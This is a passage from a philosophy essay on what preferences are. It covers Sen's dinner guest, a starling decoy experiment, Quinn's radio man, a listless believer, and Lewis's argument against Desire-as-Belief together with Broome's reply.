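| Apple | One of two apples ~ the last apple ≻ nothing |
| Last | One of two apples ~ nothing ≻ the last apple |
| None | All equal |

The first row describes the guest at a formal dinner. When she is with her sister, the second row may describe her instead, and she may take the last apple without hesitating.

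The model has two axioms. Under the first, the agent is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Under the second, her preference between two options does not change when a property that both lack starts to motivate her. So when the guest remembers her manners, she may change her mind about the last apple, but she must still prefer taking one of two apples to taking nothing.

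The first axiom resembles Broome's requirement of indifference, except that it refers to what moves the agent rather than what would justify her. If cowardice motivates Maurice, he has two different options for staying at home. If it doesn't, he has to be indifferent between them, which makes his trip to the mountains hard to explain. A companion paper, *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), distinguishes the two kinds of reason. If someone is driving dangerously, the danger is a *normative* reason for him to slow down even if he doesn't care about it. A *motivating* reason is one that actually affects what he prefers. Dietrich and List focus on motivating reasons but allow a normative reading of the same mathematics, which would be closer to Broome's view.

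Motivating reasons are the better guide to whether a preference is genuine, because they include the child's blue cup. They might also include Herb's hatred. In that case he does not care only about returns, whatever he says, but his preferences may be real. We can't use the model to find out whether this is so, because the set of motivating properties is an input to it, and which properties belong in that set is a question for psychology. Someone who adds a new property to explain every odd choice can still make almost anything fit the model.

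### Hungry starlings

An experiment on birds shows how researchers can check such an explanation. Several studies had found that animals' choices between two options change when a worse third option, a *decoy*, is present. Economists would count some of these changes as irrational, for example those that violate *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes the agent more likely to choose one that was already there. Sen's guest violates it when a second apple leads her to take the first. But animals have to learn about their options by trying them, so a decoy also changes how much they have eaten before the test. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that this simpler cause explained the earlier findings.

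Their European starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. The two options gave the same amount of food per second of delay, but there was a minute's wait between trials, so choosing the larger amount yielded more food over a session. The researchers also used two decoys, each of which gave less food per second of delay than the main options. Birds that trained with one decoy ate more in total than birds that trained with the other.

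First the researchers left out the decoys and imitated their effect on intake with extra food. The birds favoured the larger amount more strongly when they had eaten less. Then two groups of six birds trained with the decoys. In one group the decoys affected intake as usual, and the birds' preference shifted in the same direction, though this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also found apparent violations of regularity when they compared choices between two options after one kind of training with choices among three after the other. In the second group, they used extra food to equalize intake, and the violations disappeared. In both groups, adding the decoy had no detectable effect when the birds' intake was the same.

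The experiment used so few birds that it could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger could explain some earlier findings, though they don't claim it explains every inconsistency in animals. In a study of grey jays, for example, birds chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where the risk seemed greater. Birds that had collected about 25 raisins were more willing to go for the three than birds that had collected about 62. The first group may just have had more to gain from extra food.

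We could include hunger in the description of the starlings' options, as in "a large meal when hungry", or say that their preferences change as they eat, much as Fay wants soup in winter and salad in summer. Both descriptions remove the inconsistency, and Herb could use either one. But the researchers, unlike Herb, tested theirs. They varied the birds' intake with no decoy present, and they varied the decoy while keeping intake equal. The birds' choices changed with their intake, not with the decoy.

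We can test the dinner guest's reason in a similar way. If the host mentions that there is another bowl of apples in the kitchen, the guest should take the one in front of her. If she still leaves it, the rudeness of taking the last apple was not her reason. If a doctor forbids Maurice to climb, he can stay at home without being a coward, and he should be relieved. If Herb is sincere, he should be uneasy when he learns that the Fiat shares he inherited were bought in preference to Volkswagen. These reactions are collateral connections, and they give us a reason, independent of the choices we are trying to make consistent, to split an option.

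Once the options are fixed in this way, we can use transitivity and contraction consistency to test how a person's preferences fit together. Before that, a violation may come from her preferences or from a mistake in describing the options, and we can't use the axioms to find out which. Tversky's assumption about his students was reasonable because they mentioned only payoffs and probabilities when explaining their choices. If one of them had also disliked looking greedy by choosing a card over a similar one with a smaller prize, Tversky would have had to include this in the description of the gambles before counting any cycles.

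## The man who turns on radios: preference and evaluation

Sen's guest can explain why she leaves the last apple, but the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who can give no such explanation for what he does. In *Putting rationality in its place* (1993), Quinn supposes that he is in a state that is nothing more than a disposition to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else.

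The radio man's behaviour is not a reflex, because his beliefs and other desires guide it, as Smithies and Weiss point out in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. He goes into a room if he thinks there are radios inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired them with explosives. The man whom a hypnotist conditioned to drink from blue vials, by contrast, would drink from them no matter what he thought they held.

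We can also suppose that the radio man chooses consistently. He always picks the room with more silent radios, and he will pay up to a penny for each extra one. If each radio he turns on adds 1 to his utility and each penny he spends subtracts 1, his ranking of combinations of radios and pennies is complete and transitive. He never decided to be like this, so his state doesn't seem to be an intention either. Yet it sounds odd to say that he would *rather* have the radios on.

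Quinn himself used the case to argue that a desire does not make an action reasonable just by disposing someone to do it. The radio man's state may explain why he turns on a radio, but it "does not make the act sensible". Quinn thinks he lacks even a weak reason to do it when the radio is within reach and turning it on has no drawbacks. To have one, he would also need to think that he is heading towards something good or away from something bad.

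This doesn't settle whether the radio man has a preference. Quinn deliberately left open whether the state is a desire, and wrote that he was "not at all sure of the answer". To deny that it is one, we need a further premise connecting desires with reasons, which Smithies and Weiss supply. Their premise concerns *basic* desires, those that a person does not have on the strength of any other desire or belief. The argument then runs as follows:

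1. The radio man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios.
2. Every basic desire gives the person who has it some reason to act on it.
3. So his disposition is not a basic desire.

Quinn stipulates that the man does not turn on radios for the sake of anything else, so he has no other kind of desire to do it. Without a desire to turn them on, he has a broad preference for doing so but not an ordinary one.

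### Three Humean replies

David Hume held that desires are separate from beliefs about what is good, and philosophers who follow him can reject either premise of the argument.

Many of them accept a *motivational theory* of desire. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Like a broad preference, such a desire need not show in behaviour. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Janet craves a yellow mango but isn't willing to go shopping for one. If the motivational theory is right, the radio man has a desire, though an odd one. A Humean can agree with Quinn that this desire gives the man no reason to do anything, and reject the second premise.

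In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva answers the objection from the radio man and the objection that intentions and habits motivate people without being desires. The objection about intentions is more worrying for a theory of preference, because a man can intend to cycle even though he would rather drive.

Pineda-Oliva also argues that theories that explain desire by evaluation face a problem known as the death of desire. A woman who wants a garden stops wanting one, in the usual sense, once she has it, although she thinks as highly of them as before. If her desire had been only her high opinion of gardens, it should have lasted. This is less of a problem for preferences, since she can still prefer a life with a garden to a life without one.

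Other Humeans can keep the second premise and deny the first, by saying that the radio man has a reason, but a tiny one. Drai criticises arguments like Quinn's and defends the view that desires help to determine what people should do. When people say that someone has "no reason" to do something, they often mean that he has none worth mentioning. Smithies and Weiss make this point themselves about Donald Davidson's example of a man who feels a yen to drink a can of paint. They think the yen gives him a reason to drink it, which the prospect of being sick easily outweighs. A Humean may say the same kind of thing about the radio man. But we overlook the paint drinker's reason because of the sickness. When a radio is within reach and the radio man has nothing better to do, there is no stronger reason to make us overlook his, and it is still hard to see what his reason could be.

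A more promising reply is that we haven't imagined the case as Quinn describes it. People who cross a room to turn something on usually feel uneasy while it is off or pleased when it is on. Quinn leaves these feelings out, and his verdict depends on their absence. If the radio man has them, he wants the radios on, and it is much less obvious that he has no reason to turn them on.

Suppose a cleaner turns on the radio just before Quinn's man reaches it. If the man had wanted it on, he would be pleased, and if he had wanted to turn it on himself, he might be annoyed. But he is neither pleased nor annoyed, and just stops walking. His state is connected to belief and action in nearly all the ways a preference is, but it has none of a preference's connections to feeling.

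### A thought, a feeling or a liking?

Philosophers who think that the radio man lacks something disagree about what it is. Quinn thinks he lacks a thought about what is good, and T. M. Scanlon likewise says that his urge has no evaluative element. But if this means a belief, the requirement is too strong, because a hungry infant or animal can want food without having any idea of value. People also want things that they believe are worse. In a version of Mark Twain's story that Smithies and Weiss take from Nomy Arpaly, Huck Finn believes that morality requires him to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but sympathy moves him to help. Huck clearly wants Jim to get away.

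Michael Smith suggests that the radio man doesn't *like* the result, since he gets no pleasure when the radios are on. Smithies and Weiss reply that pleasure comes too late to be what he is missing. A woman may feel drawn to retirement and then find it boring, and a firefighter may feel he has to enter a burning building without expecting to enjoy it. They think the radio man lacks any tendency to feel attracted to the prospect of turning on radios, or averse to leaving them off. Feeling attracted is different from feeling compelled, since someone can feel an irresistible urge to vomit without seeing vomiting in a positive light.

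To defend their first premise, they argue that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for him to believe, just by reflecting, that he has one. Someone who feels attracted to the radios can notice the attraction, and it seems to him to count in favour of turning them on. But the radio man has to find out about his disposition by watching what he does, as a stranger would, and he learns only that he keeps turning radios on.

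The second premise is more doubtful. They defend it by saying that, in our everyday understanding of the mind, desires justify actions as well as cause them. That may be true of most desires without being part of the definition of "desire". A Humean can treat the radio man as an exception, and intuitions about such a strange man are too weak to rule this out.

A feeling of attraction is not yet a preference, because preferences are comparative. On one of the two accounts Mulligan describes, a preference is only a relation between two attitudes. If Sam is very pleased about one thing and slightly pleased about another, he prefers the first, and he needs no further state of mind that compares them. This account works less well for feelings of different kinds. If Sam admires one woman enormously and adores another a little, it isn't clear that he prefers either.

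On the other account, a preference typically begins when one thing strikes a person as better than another. Mulligan gives the example of Giorgio, who quickly looks over two new handbags and picks one. Giorgio has an impression that one is better, and Mulligan argues that such an impression, like seeing something, need not be a judgement. As Mulligan puts it, Giorgio's heart turns one way rather than another. The account fits Huck, whose heart turns against his judgement, and perhaps the hungry animal. It also explains why the radio man seems to lack a preference, since the radios never strike him as better on than off.

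### The listless believer

The reverse case is a person who evaluates without being moved. Ines believes that swimming before work would be better than staying in bed. She has thought about the cold, the lost sleep and her health, and she has no doubts. But every day when the alarm goes off, she lies there until it is time to leave. She is listless. The bed doesn't attract her much, so she isn't struggling against its comfort, and her belief about swimming has no effect on her.

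Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which seems to imply that Ines prefers swimming. On Broome's definition she appears not to, because her belief that swimming is better doesn't cause her to choose the pool. Most people would probably agree with Broome and say that she thinks swimming is better but can't bring herself to want it.

However, much depends on "typically". If Ines has been listless for only a fortnight because of an illness, the illness could be masking a disposition she still has. If she is listless all her life, we can read the definition in two ways. It may require that the state would typically cause *her* to choose the pool, which it would not, or only that states of this kind typically cause such choices in people. David Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as we do but is not moved to get rid of it. On the reading about people in general,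 Ines could likewise have a preference that leaves her unmoved. But Broome's words are about the agent herself, so the reading about Ines is more natural.

Some philosophers would say that Ines is irrational. Copp and Sobel (2002) discuss Scanlon's views on how beliefs about reasons motivate people, and his rejection of the common idea that desire is crucial to motivating action. If a rational person's belief that she has most reason to swim can get her out of bed without a desire, Ines is failing to respond to her own belief. But even if she is, that doesn't mean she prefers to swim.

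The two cases suggest keeping the disposition in the broad definition and adding an evaluation. An agent would then prefer a to b if she broadly prefers a and evaluates it as better. This excludes both the radio man and Ines. But the evaluation also has to be part of what leads the agent to choose. Suppose a pamphlet persuades the radio man that the world is better for every radio that is on, but he goes on exactly as before, and would do so even if he stopped believing it. He now has both the disposition and the evaluation, but he still turns on the radios for no reason.

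### Is preference a belief about what is better?

Broome sees a difficulty with requiring a preference to include an evaluation that leads to choice. It is then hard to say how a preference differs from a belief that one option is better.

Beliefs about betterness normally have the same effects as preferences. Someone who believes that the bicycle is better than the car will typically choose the bicycle when those are her only options, so her belief meets the definition of broad preference. The same information also tends to change both states. If she learns that the bicycle's brakes have failed, she will usually stop believing that it is better and stop preferring it. Both can take part in first-order reasoning, since "rather bike than drive" might express either one. A functionalist can count them as two states only if they differ in role. Broome finds it hard to identify such a difference,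 and tentatively suggests that a preference may just *be* a belief about betterness.

This would explain why a prize could not make anyone prefer mud to gold, since nobody can acquire a belief by deciding to have it. Transitivity would be consistency among beliefs, as it was on the horn of Mandler's dilemma that treats preferences as judgements. Reasoning with preferences would be no more mysterious than reasoning with other beliefs, such as beliefs about the weather.

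But preferring something differs from believing it is better. If Ana prefers soup and Ben prefers salad, neither has to think the other is mistaken, but they do disagree if she believes soup is better and he believes salad is. Broome could reply that Ana believes only that soup is better *for her*. That reply is less convincing for Huck, who wants Jim to escape but does not believe this is better in any sense he could state.

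Philosophers often say that beliefs and desires have different *directions of fit*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recall Anscombe's story of a man who shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Suppose the man puts margarine in his basket. If butter was on his list, he has bought the wrong thing, and if the detective wrote "butter", the detective's record is wrong. A belief is like the detective's record, which should match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list, which the world should be made to match.

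Sobel and Copp doubt that anyone can turn this picture into a definition. We can't define a belief as a state that goes away when the evidence is against it, and a desire as one that remains, because a stubborn man's beliefs can survive any evidence and a fickle fan may stop wanting her team to win as soon as it is losing. If we say instead that beliefs *ought* to fit the world, a preference for the bicycle may be like a belief too. On Mulligan's account, for example, preferring one thing to another is correct only if the first is better.

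### Lewis's argument

In two papers, published in 1988 and 1996, David Lewis tried to show mathematically that desires are not beliefs about what is good. He argued against the *Desire-as-Belief* thesis, which says that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good.

Let A be the claim that a town builds a bridge, and write Å for the claim that A is good. P(Å) is the probability a woman gives to Å, and V(A) measures how much she desires A. To keep things simple, Å gives the bridge a value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then the thesis says

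V(A) = P(Å).

Lewis assumed a version of decision theory on which V(A) is an average of the values of the ways A could come true, weighted by their probabilities *given A*, so possibilities in which nobody builds the bridge don't count. He also assumed that rational people revise their probabilities in the standard way when they learn something. The argument has four steps.

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it has to hold after the woman gets any piece of news, as well as before. If she learns that the town is building the bridge, her desire for it should equal P(Å | A), the probability that it is good given that it is built.
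2. Learning A should not change how much she desires A. This is the *Invariance* assumption. V(A) was already an average over the cases in which A is true, and learning A leaves those cases as they were.
3. So P(Å) has to equal P(Å | A). In other words, A and Å must be independent, so that learning that the town is building the bridge tells her nothing about whether it is good.
4. But independence can't survive every piece of news, and some news makes the two probabilities differ.

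Suppose the claims A and Å are independent and each has a probability of one half. A friend on the council, who knows the facts, then tells her only that at least one of them is true.

| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Built and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

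The bridge would be good in two of the three remaining cases, so P(Å) is now 2/3. But it is good in only one of the two cases where the town builds it, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2. The woman's belief that the bridge would be good has grown stronger, while the average that determines her desire hasn't changed. The thesis requires her desire to be 2/3, but decision theory requires it to be 1/2.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Learning that at least one of the claims is true always leaves P(Å | A) unchanged, because it rules out only a case in which A is false. But P(Å) is divided by the earlier probability that at least one was true, here 3/4, so it rises unless the woman was already certain of the news or gave Å no chance. Lewis concluded that the thesis holds only in trivial cases.

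### Expected goodness instead

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that no one needs the thesis Lewis refuted. Humeans and their opponents should both accept instead that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their *expected* goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. In the bridge example, decision theory takes the expectation over the two cases in which the town builds the bridge. This gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ both before and after the news, so the conflict doesn't arise.

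The change is sensible even without Lewis's argument, because how sure someone is that a thing is good is different from how good it is. Suppose the woman is certain that a new footpath would be slightly good, with a value of 1. She thinks the bridge has an 80 per cent chance of having a value of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of having a value of −5. She is surer that the footpath would be good, but the bridge has an expected value of 7. If she is rational, she will want the bridge more.

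The same distinction limits what Broome can say about preference. Suppose a commuter knows that the train will get her to work comfortably, which is worth 8 to her. The bus is worth 10 if the road is clear and 0 if it isn't, and she thinks the chance of a clear road is 60 per cent. The bus has an expected value of 6, so she prefers the train, even though she thinks the bus will probably turn out better. Her preference is therefore not a belief about which option will turn out better. If it is a belief about betterness at all, it is about which option is better given what she knows.

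Broome's thesis, which Lewis called "desire by necessity", has met an objection similar to the one Broome was answering. *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) shows that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

Other critics have attacked Lewis's assumptions. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory he used. In that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, and anything the person already knows has a value of zero. So once the woman has learned that the town is building the bridge, V(A) is zero, however much she welcomed the news. The second step requires her to desire the bridge as much after learning of it as before, which is not possible in general. Stefánsson, in *Desires,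 beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes that several notable philosophers besides Lewis have relied on Invariance.

Giving up Invariance doesn't rescue the simple thesis, though. Without assuming Invariance, Stefánsson and Bradley refute every version with only two levels of goodness. The bridge shows the problem with these versions. When the woman knows that the town is building it, her desire for it is zero on the standard scale, but she may still think there is an even chance that it is good. Stefánsson and Bradley are more hopeful about views that connect desire with expectations over many levels of goodness, provided that the content of a claim such as "the bridge is good" is not fixed.

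Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit explore a related way out in *Desire Beyond Belief*. Perhaps "A is good" makes a different claim depending on the state of mind of the person who thinks it, just as "It is raining here" makes a different claim in Leeds than in Rome. If so, Å would not be the same claim before and after the woman gets the news, and Lewis's calculation would not apply.

Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), proved a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggested that his opponents could escape it by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams, in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), replies that versions of Lewis's argument arise again under some formulations of causal decision theory, and that the formulation that avoids them is open to other objections.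 Campbell, in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017), argues that Lewis's argument is unsound because it rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles.

So the mathematics rules out the simplest way of equating desires with beliefs, but probably not every way. According to Broome's thesis, a rational person's desires *match* the expected goodness of things, but two different states can match, so the thesis doesn't establish that desires and beliefs are the same. A Humean can also accept the thesis, for example by holding that what is good for someone depends on what she wants.

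Ines's case is more useful here than the bridge example. She expects more good from swimming than from staying in bed but doesn't want it more, so she seems to violate Broome's requirement. She can violate it, though, only if wanting to swim is different from believing that swimming would be better. Broome could reply that she does prefer swimming, that her preference is a belief that fails to move her, and that her fault is not acting on it. But Ines would probably say that she wishes she wanted to swim.
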